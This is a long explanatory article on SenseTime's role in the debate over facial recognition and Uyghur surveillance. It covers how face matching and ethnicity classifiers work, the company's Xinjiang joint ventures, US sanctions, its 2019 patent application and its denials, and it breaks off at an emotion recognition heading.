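# SenseTime in the debate over facial recognition ethics and surveillance

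## SenseTime and the kinds of facial analysis in dispute

SenseTime is an artificial intelligence company based in Hong Kong. It became known for facial recognition and has sold much of its software for managing and monitoring Chinese cities. Since 2019 the US government has sanctioned it over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group living mainly in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The company denies any part in this surveillance. It has also published a code of ethics, so it often comes up in debates about the value of such codes. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of facial analysis people mean, because "facial recognition" is a loose name for several tasks that work differently and can do different kinds of harm.

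SenseTime grew out of a computer vision group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), which Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist with a doctorate from MIT, set up in 2001 to work on software that interprets images. In 2014 his team's DeepID software reached 99.15 per cent accuracy on Labelled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs that researchers used to rank systems, and overtook Facebook's DeepFace, according to the South China Morning Post. Tang founded SenseTime the same year with Xu Li, who has a CUHK doctorate and became chief executive. CUHK traces the company's technology to the research of Tang's team. The venture capital firm IDG invested the first $10 million, according to a 2020 profile in The Wire China.

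Reports of SenseTime's accuracy differ. The Wire China gives the 2014 figure as 98.5 per cent, while the South China Morning Post, in *SenseTime defied US sanction to raise capital in Hong Kong*, cites 99.55 per cent in 2015, against 97.5 per cent for the human eye. SenseTime (2020) claimed to have built the first computer system with higher "detection accuracy" than human sight. The differences between these figures matter less than the benchmark task, which is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. This is much easier than finding one person among millions.

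In 2018 Alibaba led a $600 million investment in SenseTime, and soon afterwards China's Ministry of Science and Technology named the company to its "National Team" for AI, alongside the far larger Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A state-owned fund holds a golden share in SenseTime, a stake with special rights. The company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 30 December 2021, three weeks after a US sanction barred Americans from investing in it. The sale still raised HK$6.64 billion, and Xu told the South China Morning Post that withdrawing would have closed the same route to other sanctioned technology firms. Tang died in December 2023. SenseTime now also develops generative models, which produce text and images. Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent in April 2024 after it announced the SenseNova 5.0 model.

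Not all of SenseTime's older business involves faces. By 2022 it was selling software to property and finance companies, smartphone makers, carmakers and local governments, and it calls the government line its smart city business. In Shanghai's Changning district, the road management system uses 1,000 cameras to spot illegal parking and flooding. But SenseTime has also acknowledged working with China's public security bureaus (the police), and the Chinese market for watching people is very large. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) drew on some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found that officials were buying surveillance technology in the biggest cities and the smallest hamlets, though coordination was "partial at best".

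### How software matches a face

Most face matching follows the same steps, which the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, set out in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

1. A detector finds a face in an image, then straightens, crops and shrinks it, often to a square only 112 or 256 pixels wide.
2. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, each with an identity label, until pictures of the same person yield similar lists and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.
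3. A comparison routine treats two templates as vectors, a and b, and measures how close they lie. It may use the straight-line distance or the angle between them, for instance through the cosine (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which nears 1 as the vectors come to point the same way. The result is a similarity score.
4. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match when the score reaches it.

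The threshold can be set higher to reduce false matches, but the system then misses more true ones. Each developer uses its own scale, so the score is not a probability, and a low score may only mean that one of the photographs was blurred. In criminal investigations, police usually set no threshold. The system returns the most similar faces in the database, whether or not the right person is among them, and a human reviewer picks from the results.

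Large collections of faces have commercial value because companies can use them to train facial analysis systems. In a 2018 talk at MIT, Tang showed that the number of faces under study had grown from 300,000 in 2015 to 200 million by 2017. The Wire China took this growth as a sign of one of SenseTime's competitive advantages, its freedom from privacy laws.

Operators use facial recognition in two ways. In facial verification, or one-to-one matching, the system checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In facial identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database for the person in an image. The same error rate can produce far more false matches in identification. Software that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 200 would score well on a benchmark of pairs, but would produce about 5,000 false matches if an operator ran one face against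 a database of 1,000,000 people. The best systems are now far more accurate than that. The National Academies report that, with standardised photographs of cooperative subjects, 99.9 per cent of searches in a database of 12 million mugshots return the right entry. Accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not cooperating and the camera is badly placed, as is usual on a street.

Verification, the technique used to unlock a phone with a face scan, can also be harmful. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, told The Wire China that checkpoints in Xinjiang use face scans to confirm that Uyghurs match their identity cards.

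Attribute recognition is a separate task in which software labels a face or body by traits such as age, sex or the presence of glasses, without needing to identify the person. At SenseTime's Beijing headquarters, a reporter for The Wire China saw a demonstration of shop cameras that sort customers by age and gender. Ethnicity recognition, which applies labels such as Uyghur or Han, and emotion recognition, which infers a person's feelings or state of mind from the face, voice or body, also belong to this category.

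Sources disagree about whether "facial recognition" includes facial analysis of age, race or sex. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that a federal audit office included such analysis under the term in 2021. The National Academies left it out of their study because people do not normally call it face recognition. A claim or denial about "facial recognition" may therefore not cover ethnicity labels. One system can both identify people and label their ethnicity in the same video, and an operator who stores the results can then search them by group as well as by name.

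### Who decides what the labels are

A face-matching network learns from identity labels, which are objectively right or wrong because two photographs either show the same person or do not. An ethnicity classifier needs a different kind of label. Its developers choose a list of groups, collect photographs, and label each one as Uyghur, Han or another group on the list, either by eye or from a record. The network learns which pixel patterns go with each label, and it scores a new face against the listed groups only. Emotion recognition works in much the same way, but it has a further weakness. The people who label the training photographs see expressions rather than feelings, so the label "angry" means that somebody thought the person looked angry.

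A template made only for matching can unintentionally carry some of this information. The National Academies mention that templates can reveal a person's sex. Such traces are very different from a product feature, such as a field for "Uyghur" on an operator's screen, which someone has to decide to build.

The clearest published case comes from Hikvision, a competitor of SenseTime. In 2019 IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, found that Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera as able to analyse sex, ethnicity "(such as Uyghurs, Han)", skin colour, glasses, masks, caps and beards with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Of China's 56 officially recognised ethnic groups, the description named the Han, the largest, and the Uyghurs, whom the authorities were then detaining en masse. Hikvision took the page down after IPVM asked about it. IPVM found no other Chinese camera that was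 openly advertised as recognising Uyghurs, though it suspected manufacturers of keeping quiet about the feature. The case shows that a large Chinese vendor chose to market facial analysis using these categories, but it is not evidence of what SenseTime sold.

A classifier that is 90 per cent accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as Uyghur. In an invented example, not based on figures for any SenseTime product, cameras scan 1,000,000 people once each, and 1 per cent of them are Uyghur. The classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for both Uyghurs and everyone else. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 Uyghurs and wrongly flags 99,000 of the other 990,000 people, so about 8 per cent of the 108,000 flags are correct.

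How often the classifier is right depends heavily on where the cameras are. Uyghurs make up about one per cent of China's population. In Xinjiang their share is about 45 per cent, according to the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), so the same classifier would mostly be right there.

| Per 1,000,000 scans (illustration) | 1% Uyghur | 45% Uyghur |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs flagged | 9,000 | 405,000 |
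| Others flagged | 99,000 | 55,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 8% | about 88% |

The main objection would apply even to a perfect classifier. At 100 per cent accuracy the false flags disappear, but the system in the first column now picks out all 10,000 Uyghurs, instead of 9,000, for being Uyghur. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that such analytics are "not permissible from an international human rights perspective". Her complaint was that they single out one group for persecution. A vendor can answer a complaint about accuracy by improving the product, but a more accurate product would make the problem Wang describes worse.

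### Xinjiang and the charges against SenseTime

China's government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in May 2014, after riots in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks that it blamed on separatists and religious extremists. From 2017, the authorities sent large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims to guarded facilities they called vocational education and training centres. OHCHR interviewed 40 people, examined official documents and satellite images, and concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention occurred there at least from 2017 to 2019. It could not confirm a total; estimates noted by a UN committee in 2018 ranged from tens of thousands to over a million. OHCHR also described reports of cameras with facial recognition across the region, a police platform that flagged people for follow-up, and checkpoints where officers systematically stopped members of ethnic minorities while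 others went through "green channels". Beijing says the centres taught Chinese, law and job skills to people at risk of extremism, who were free to leave and had all graduated by December 2019. None of the former detainees OHCHR interviewed had been able to leave. The State Council Information Office's *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025) credits lawful counter-terrorism with ending the attacks and calls the allegations of genocide and forced labour "lies". In December 2026, China's mission to the United Nations rejected further accusations as groundless, according to CGTN's *China refutes US human rights accusations* (2026). SBS News, in *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026), described facilities that were still expanding and may hold hundreds of thousands of people. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), judged that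 a decade of repression amounted to crimes against humanity.

Police in the region are also still buying surveillance technology. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, Kondi (2026) used government and corporate records to trace surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found that police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-based biometric technology. The sanctioned manufacturers named in Kondi's summary are Uniview and Hikvision, so this is evidence about the industry more than about SenseTime.

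Others have named SenseTime directly. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology, in October 2019, and the Treasury imposed the investment ban in December 2021. Uyghur groups and human rights advocates welcomed the 2019 listing, and journalists and scholars of AI ethics have since taken up the case. Critics accuse SenseTime of helping the authorities watch Uyghurs in Xinjiang through its software and joint ventures there. They also accuse it of developing software that labels people by ethnicity or emotion, and point to a patent that mentions Uyghurs. Finally, they accuse it of ethics washing, publishing a code of ethics to improve its image without letting the code constrain what it sells.

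## SenseTime's business in Xinjiang and its denials

The most direct evidence tying SenseTime to Xinjiang concerns two joint ventures, Tangli Technology and SenseNets. SenseTime owned 51 per cent of Tangli and 49 per cent of SenseNets, but had sold both stakes by the time the US government put SenseTime on the Entity List in October 2019. Its executives and spokespeople have given several accounts of who uses its software, and these are hard to reconcile.

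### Tangli and SenseNets

SenseTime set up Tangli in November 2017 with Leon, a major supplier of data analysis and surveillance technology in Xinjiang. Tangli's business was "smart policing", according to a Financial Times report excerpted in The China Project's *'Automated racism'*. SenseTime sold its whole stake to Leon in April 2019. The Financial Times called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in the region.

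SenseTime had majority control of a new company for about seventeen months, but some later reports get the deal wrong. Lau (2021), in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO*, writes that SenseTime sold 51 per cent of Leon itself, which would have made SenseTime the former owner of an established Xinjiang surveillance contractor. SenseTime's tie to the new company was still substantial, because the venture existed to serve police in Xinjiang during the years of mass detention.

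Tangli continued its work after SenseTime sold its shares in the company. Leon said that Tangli would continue with its strategy and that its research team had mastered the key technologies. The sale would not have removed any SenseTime software Tangli had already installed for the police.

SenseTime founded SenseNets in 2015 with NetPosa, then China's largest maker of video surveillance systems, according to Caixin Global's *Shenzhen Facial Recognition Firm Remains Silent After Major Data Leak Revealed* (2019). SenseNets sold facial recognition and crowd analysis, and one of its promotional videos showed a series of cameras tracking a suspect until the police made an arrest. In *SenseNets*, Li describes the company as a supplier to Skynet, China's national camera surveillance system. SenseTime gave up its stake in July 2018. Kang Ho, a spokesperson, later told The Wire China that it had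 done so "out of business considerations".

In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher at the non-profit GDI Foundation, announced that SenseNets had left a database online for months without a password. It held records on about 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. EFF, a digital rights organisation, says the records included national ID numbers, ethnicity, nationality, phone numbers, dates of birth, home addresses, employers and photographs. Over 24 hours the database also collected 6.7 million location points, with tags such as "mosque", "hotel" and "police station". Gevers told The Wire China that it was "clearly meant as a database for security purposes". SenseNets made no public statement, but by 14 February a firewall was blocking access to the database.

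About 730,000 people in the database, or 28 per cent, were Uyghurs. That is well below the Uyghur share of Xinjiang's population, so it is not evidence that SenseNets tracked mainly Uyghurs. The ethnicity field and the mosque tags are more troubling, because together they would let an operator find the Uyghurs who had been near a mosque that day. The ethnicity entries could have come from identity records, so they do not prove that SenseNets' cameras could recognise ethnicity from a face.

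How far this implicates SenseTime depends partly on when Gevers found the database, and the sources disagree. The Wire China says he found it after SenseTime's exit, and EFF says he found it in February 2019. Caixin Global reports that the GDI Foundation found it in July 2018, the month SenseTime sold its stake, and warned SenseNets, which did not reply. EFF also says the data was exposed for half a year, which fits the earlier date better.

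If Caixin Global is right, SenseNets probably built the database while SenseTime was still a co-owner, so SenseTime could not claim that it began after the sale. But the 24 hours of location data that Gevers publicised in February 2019 were recorded about seven months after the sale. The warning and the sale both came in July, but this does not show that SenseTime knew of the warning or sold because of it. The Wire China describes the sale as part of a wider effort to lower the company's profile in security work, which would be enough to explain it. The published details of the database also do not show whose algorithms matched the faces.

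SenseTime was the minority partner in SenseNets, its joint venture with NetPosa. In 2020 the US government listed SenseNets as a subsidiary of NetPosa. SenseTime put its name and money into a company that tracked people across Xinjiang, perhaps while SenseTime was still a shareholder, but this does not show that SenseTime ran the tracking.

### What the company has said

SenseTime's most direct statement about its business in Xinjiang comes from *We Have Been Harmonized* (2019), a book by the journalist Kai Strittmatter. Darren Byler cites page 170 of it in his New Lines Institute article, *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*, which quotes a SenseTime spokesperson as saying that the software was "being used in Xinjiang" and had brought "some good feedback". The article first attributed the admission to Megvii, a rival company, and a note at the top says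 Byler changed this after receiving new information from Strittmatter. The admission rests on one journalist's account, and the quotation as Byler gives it does not include the product, customer or date.

In September 2019, a month before the US listing, chief executive Xu Li told a Bloomberg conference in Singapore that SenseTime did not sell directly to the Chinese government, but that agencies such as the police bought its products through third parties. He added that SenseTime neither owned its customers' data nor had access to it. Caixin Global published Bloomberg's report of his remarks as *AI Upstart SenseTime’s Valuation Passes $7.5 Billion, CEO Says* (2019). Kang told The Wire China that some government contracts came through state-owned companies that work on smart-city projects, which suggests who some of the third parties were.

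SenseTime made its broadest denial in a written statement that The Wire China published in May 2020: "SenseTime's technology has never been applied for any unethical practices." The statement also contested any involvement in "the so-called repression in Xinjiang". The magazine reported that SenseTime insisted its technology was not used in Xinjiang and denied doing business with security forces there. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) describes an earlier, narrower denial, in which SenseTime told the New York Times it had no knowledge of anyone using its technology to profile Uyghurs.

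Some of these statements are compatible. A company that sells through intermediaries can truthfully say that it has no contracts with the Xinjiang police, even if they use its software. The quoted 2020 denial is also consistent with the spokesperson's admission if SenseTime regards the use in Xinjiang as ethical. A Chinese company may well share Beijing's view that the policing there is lawful counter-terrorism. In that case, though, the denial is very weak evidence of where the software went.

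The claim that the technology was not used in Xinjiang at all is harder to defend. It contradicts the spokesperson in Strittmatter's book, unless the company meant only that the use had stopped by 2020. It also seems inconsistent with the majority stake SenseTime held in Tangli, a policing company.

Xu's account also makes the word "never" harder to justify. If police buy through third parties and SenseTime does not see its customers' data, the company has limited means of finding out what they do with its software. It could say that it knew of no abuse, as it told the New York Times. But to say that no abuse had ever happened, it would have needed to track how police used its products after resellers sold them, and Xu had presented the company's lack of access to customers' data as a virtue.

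### The Entity List designation

On 7 October 2019, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List. Twenty were public bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, eighteen bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Hikvision, Megvii and Yitu. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes the public bodies as "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies as "enabling" them. It lists all 28 on the same ground, that they "have been implicated" in abuses during China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

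The legal test is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments applies the test by majority vote. The test is far below the standard of a criminal trial, and the law did not require the department to hear the companies first. The rule does not include whatever facts the committee had about SenseTime. It mentions no SenseTime product, contract or customer, although Lau attributes to the bureau a statement that Chinese security agencies had used the company's DeepID software. The rule gives addresses in Xinjiang for Hikvision and several of the other companies, but only a Beijing address for SenseTime. The listing is therefore poor evidence of what SenseTime did, although it is a good record of the US government's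 conclusion.

SenseTime (2019) replied on 8 October that it was "deeply disappointed" and would work with the authorities to resolve the matter. It said that it obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of ethics for AI. The English statement mentions neither Xinjiang nor Uyghurs. Megvii's reply, unlike SenseTime's, included figures that outsiders could at least try to check. According to Elegant (2019), in *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist*, Megvii said that there were "no grounds" for its inclusion on the blacklist, and that projects in Xinjiang had supplied about 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first half of 2019.

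Under the listing, exporters need a licence to supply SenseTime, and the bureau refuses licences for most items by default. Analysts told The Wire China that some listed companies got around the restriction by buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad, and that others had stockpiled them. Products made outside the United States could also be exempt if American content made up less than 25 per cent of their value. Xu Bing, a SenseTime board member, said that the company had prepared for sanctions and held "a sufficient level of hardware reserve".

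A change of wording then narrowed the listing further, at least as SenseTime reads it. The original entry read only "Sense Time". In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) replaced it with "Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd." and kept "Sense Time" as an alias. SenseTime's prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, filed in August 2021, cited an opinion from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed that the restrictions covered only this subsidiary. The prospectus also said that the listing had caused no "material adverse impact" on the business. IPVM spotted the passage and shared it with Axios.

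The lawyers had a reasonable case. Fenwick, another law firm, notes that Entity List restrictions have historically not passed to other companies through ownership. But the alias is the name everyone uses for the whole group. Bloomberg News' *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction* observed that the 2020 wording seemed to add company units without lifting the wider ban, and that it was unclear whether the Commerce Department had intended SenseTime's reading. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios that "Beijing SenseTime's placement" on the list was based on information available to the department, but did not clarify how much of the group the listing covered.

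Even on the narrow reading, the listed subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, is important. It owned 68 of the 100 patents that SenseTime called material to its business. The copyright notice on the company's main website still named Beijing SenseTime in July 2021, but named Shanghai SenseTime by 20 August, the day of the filing.

SenseTime appears to still be on the list. SpyLedger, an unofficial tracker of surveillance companies, showed the designation as active in June 2026, and removing an entry takes a unanimous vote of the committee. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change under a trade deal with China. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extends it, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The change would cover companies that Beijing SenseTime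 owns but not Beijing SenseTime's parent, which limits its effect on SenseTime.

### The argument over American motives

Many people in China saw the 2019 listing as a move in the trade war. Matt Sheehan, who has written a book on US-Chinese technology ties, told The Wire China that people there saw it as an attempt to "undercut leading Chinese firms with a gesture to human rights". The announcement came days before high-level trade talks, which encouraged this suspicion, though the Commerce Department said the two were unrelated. The grounds were also unusual, because the United States had used the list mainly to protect national security and had apparently never before used it to punish companies over human rights.

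The choice of companies gives some support to the argument that the 2019 listing was meant to slow China's AI industry. Byler counts close to 1,400 private firms competing for security and information technology contracts in Xinjiang by 2018. The eight companies listed included five of the fifteen that China's science ministry had named as national AI champions. A government with that aim would have picked much the same companies. But they were also some of the most capable suppliers, so they could have been chosen as a first step in disrupting surveillance in Xinjiang. The list also included twenty public bodies, which are harder to explain as commercial rivals.

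Later events show that trade politics influences the list. The 2025 suspension was part of a trade deal. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved more than a hundred additions, and that the Trump administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. That influence does not settle whether the accusation against SenseTime was true, since a government can have a selfish reason for making a well-founded charge. When the Treasury added its investment ban in 2021, SenseTime said it regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical disputes", which addresses the motive but does not explain Tangli or SenseNets.

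Uyghurs abroad and their advocates gave The Wire China differing views of Washington's decision to list SenseTime. Ziba Murat, a Uyghur-American in Florida who had not heard from her mother in Xinjiang since 2018, called the listing "overdue" and said that American companies should not be complicit in human rights violations. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project considered it the most concrete action anyone had yet taken over the crisis. Otkur Arslan, an activist in the Netherlands, thought it "symbolic at best", because SenseTime was only one of many suppliers and he had seen no improvement in Xinjiang.

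## Software that labels ethnicity and emotion

In April 2019 the New York Times named SenseTime in a report that Chinese police were using AI to pick out Uyghurs, often far from Xinjiang. Three months later the company filed a patent application that described a search for a bearded Uyghur man. The report and the application make up most of the case against SenseTime over ethnicity recognition, and the case over emotion recognition is much weaker.

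### The New York Times investigation

Paul Mozur, who wrote the report, spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems, according to The China Project. He also reviewed police databases, procurement documents and the AI companies' advertising. He found police using facial recognition to track Uyghurs in wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou. In the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia, the authorities ran a system that screened residents 500,000 times in one month to check whether they were Uyghurs. The figure counts checks, so it may include the same person many times.

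Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. One tender, from Shaanxi province, specified cameras that "should support facial recognition to identify Uighur/non-Uighur attributes". China's Ministry of Public Security did not answer the newspaper's questions, as Hong Kong Free Press (2019) noted.

Some of the surveillance Mozur described used facial identification. Police had compiled face databases of people with criminal records, mental illnesses or a history of drug use, and of people who had petitioned the government over grievances. Ethnicity recognition also lets police in a city with few Uyghur residents look for Uyghur visitors they have never registered.

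Accounts of what the newspaper said about SenseTime vary in strength. *Chinese government starts using racist AI systems* (Flood, 2019) lists Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk as the companies "behind the software". Flood writes separately that Hikvision had offered a "minority recognition function" and began phasing it out in 2018. According to IPVM, the newspaper identified the same four companies as having "developed and advertised" Uyghur analytics. According to Axios, the newspaper reported that SenseTime provided facial recognition software to authorities who used it to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

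The three accounts make different claims. A company that supplied the face-matching software would still be "behind" the system even if another vendor supplied the ethnicity labels. None of the accounts connects SenseTime to Sanmenxia or to a particular tender. The investigation is strong evidence that police wanted and used ethnicity recognition, but these accounts of it show little more about SenseTime's role than that it was listed as a supplier.

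Experts told the newspaper that this was the first known case of a government intentionally using AI for racial profiling. Much of the earlier criticism of facial recognition was about unintended bias. For example, a system trained on too few photographs of Black women may make more mistakes about them, a problem its developers can reduce with better data. A University of Notre Dame summary of Mozur's *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* draws this contrast, describing Western algorithms as having racism "unintentionally baked into" them.

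An ethnicity classifier is hard to build by accident. Conor Healy of IPVM explained why in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021), an expert report to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. According to Healy, a developer would need thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour to prepare them, on top of the work needed for face matching.

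The Chinese embassy in Washington said that cameras in public places in Xinjiang did not "target any specific ethnicity", according to Asher-Schapiro's *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. Even if that is true, it does not explain the tender from Shaanxi.

### The 2019 patent application

SenseTime filed the patent application in July 2019. IPVM found it, along with similar ones from Huawei, Megvii and others, and shared them with the BBC in January 2021. It describes software that tags each face with attributes such as age group and ethnicity. An operator enters tags and gets back the people who match. The application's example is a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* adds a second example, a Uyghur wearing a mask, and reports that the stated purpose was more efficient "security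 protection".

A SenseTime spokeswoman told the BBC that the references were "regrettable". She said the company began developing its code of ethics in mid-2019 and that the patent predated the code.

In July 2019, at about the time it started work on its ethics code, SenseTime applied to patent a system that could profile Uyghurs. The patent lawyers may have prepared the text months earlier and never spoken to the people drafting the code, but SenseTime had known since at least April that the use of its technology for such profiling was a public controversy, because the New York Times had asked about it. The company replied then that it knew of no such use.

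In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, SenseTime also responded to the American accusations, saying that it "was not, and never will be, involved in the so-called racial profiling". That is hard to reconcile with the application, unless "involved" means only carrying out the profiling and not designing tools for it.

Other companies responded differently to IPVM's findings. Huawei said identifying race had never been part of the research project and that it would ask to delete the reference. Baidu, whose patent mentioned ethnicity but not Uyghurs, said such notes illustrate how a model works and do not represent its expected use. This is a reasonable point about patents in general, since applicants often include examples they never build. Megvii said it would withdraw its application and that it "has not developed" ethnic-labelling products. In the words the BBC quotes, SenseTime expresses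 regret about the references but does not say whether it had built the feature.

### Patent, product and deployment

A patent application shows that a company's engineers thought of a feature and that the company wanted to protect it, but not that the feature worked or that anyone could buy it. A manual, a price list or a test report might be evidence of a product, and a contract or records from a working system would be evidence of deployment.

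IPVM found product documents for several of SenseTime's competitors. A software kit from the camera maker Dahua listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes it could recognise. Alibaba's developer guide included the question of whether a face was Uyghur. A confidential Huawei report from January 2018 recorded that Megvii's system had "passed" a test of a "Uyghur alarm", which makes Megvii's later denial hard to believe. Huawei said this was only a test.

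Healy cites no such document for SenseTime. The company appears in a section headed "PRC Corporations Offering Uyghur Face Detection", but the only evidence in its entry is the patent application, which does not show that SenseTime offered this feature. IPVM found much of its material on companies' public websites, so a more careful company could have sold the same feature without mentioning it there.

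| Kind of evidence | Example from another company | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Huawei, July 2018: labels "Han" and "Uyghur" | July 2019: search for a Uyghur man with a beard |
| Product | Dahua software kit with a Uyghur label | Named in press reports; Healy cites no product document |
| Deployment | Hikvision contract with a county on Hainan | Reported use in Xinjiang, which the company denies; no known contract for ethnicity labels |

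A Hikvision contract gives reason to be cautious about company assurances. Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had removed its minority recognition function through a firmware update, and cited the New York Times in support. But IPVM pointed out that the Times's statement that Hikvision was phasing the function out came from an unnamed source. An 85-page contract then came to light in which Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, bought a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration". The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) quotes Charles Rollet of IPVM, who doubted that Hikvision had ever phased the technology out. The evidence against SenseTime includes nothing comparable to this contract.

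### What the police ask for

Human Rights Watch bases its argument on police requirements rather than on a SenseTime manual. Maya Wang, its China researcher, told BBC News that the Ministry of Public Security requires video surveillance networks to detect ethnicity, particularly that of Uyghurs. By this reasoning, any company that sells such systems to the police must be able to provide ethnicity detection. Rollet applies the same reasoning to any facial recognition company with police customers, which SenseTime has acknowledged having.

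There is good evidence that the police want software that labels ethnicity. A draft ministry standard that IPVM uncovered in December 2017 included "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published it, but a national standard from the same year calls for "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming groups. Officially, such standards only recommend the feature, though a supplier of the standards advised treating "recommended" as mandatory. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* names Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision as co-authors of the 2017 standard and Yitu as a co-author of a later one. SenseTime is not among them. Dahua denies any role.

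IPVM also found 12 government projects from January 2018 to October 2019 that required Uyghur analytics. The buyers included police in Beijing's Chaoyang district, a court in Guangxi and an armed police unit in Qingdao. IPVM acknowledged that the documents did not show who supplied the analytics.

The patent applications may show the influence of these requirements. SenseTime's proposed dividing people into "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown", and Megvii's, filed a month earlier, had the same five labels. The list is odd because a Uyghur is also non-Han and a Kazakh is both non-Han and non-Uyghur, so two competitors are unlikely to have invented it separately. They may have been working from the same customer specification, or one could have copied the other.

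Wang's conclusion that every police supplier must have the feature still goes beyond the evidence. Twelve projects are very few compared with the tens of thousands of surveillance purchases that ChinaFile examined, even if there are more such projects, as IPVM expects. Police can also buy face matching from one company and attribute recognition from another. The standards gave SenseTime a strong commercial reason to develop ethnicity recognition, and the patent application suggests that it responded, but neither proves that SenseTime sold the feature.

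The draft standard required only 70 per cent accuracy. In the earlier example of a crowd that is 1 per cent Uyghur, accuracy at that level would cut the share of correct flags from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Human Rights Watch wants companies to immediately stop selling surveillance equipment, software and systems to the Chinese police, and to stop maintaining what they have already sold. This demand would make sense even for a supplier that had never built an ethnicity label, since police can also use ordinary face matching against Uyghurs. Ending maintenance would be especially awkward for SenseTime because police buy its products through third parties, so it would have to stop supporting those resellers too.

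### The Treasury designation

On 10 December 2021 the US Treasury put SenseTime Group Limited on its NS-CMIC List, which bars Americans from trading in the securities of the companies on it. The announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, claims that a wholly owned subsidiary, Shenzhen SenseTime, had developed programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It also claims that the subsidiary's patent applications highlighted an ability to identify Uyghurs with beards, sunglasses and masks.

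The patent applications are the only evidence the Treasury cited for what SenseTime had developed. The Treasury may have had more evidence that it kept private, but its public reasoning treats a feature described in a patent application as a program that SenseTime had developed. A patent application alone cannot show that.

The legal ground was also broader than the accusation, since a firm that had never worked on ethnicity recognition could meet it. The Treasury needed to find only that SenseTime owned or controlled a company that operates, or has operated, in China's surveillance technology sector. On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned two senior Xinjiang officials, Shohrat Zakir and Erken Tuniyaz, under a different order, for leading bodies engaged in serious human rights abuse. It did not apply that order to SenseTime.

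Just before discussing SenseTime, the Treasury's announcement describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the database system that Xinjiang's police use to flag people. Citing press reports, the Treasury said the platform looks exclusively for Uyghurs based on their appearance. The New York Times had used very similar words about facial recognition systems across China, so the Treasury may have confused the two. The Treasury did not allege that SenseTime supplied the platform.

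The next day, SenseTime "strongly" opposed the designation in its *Company Statement* (2021), calling the accusations "unfounded" and saying that they reflected a "fundamental misperception" of the company. It also said that it had a code of ethics and had complied with applicable laws "in all material respects", and that an ethics council of internal and external experts oversaw its business.

SenseTime called the Treasury's allegations "unfounded" but did not answer any of them specifically. It did not say whether Shenzhen SenseTime had built a program that recognises Uyghurs, or mention the patent applications the Treasury had cited, whose references to Uyghurs SenseTime had called regrettable eleven months earlier. If SenseTime regretted the wording of an application but had never developed the feature, it could have said so. Its lawyers may have advised against going into detail because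 the company was about to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its point about legal compliance does not answer the accusation, because the Treasury had not accused it of breaking Chinese law, and Chinese police standards recommend ethnicity recognition.

### Emotion recognition

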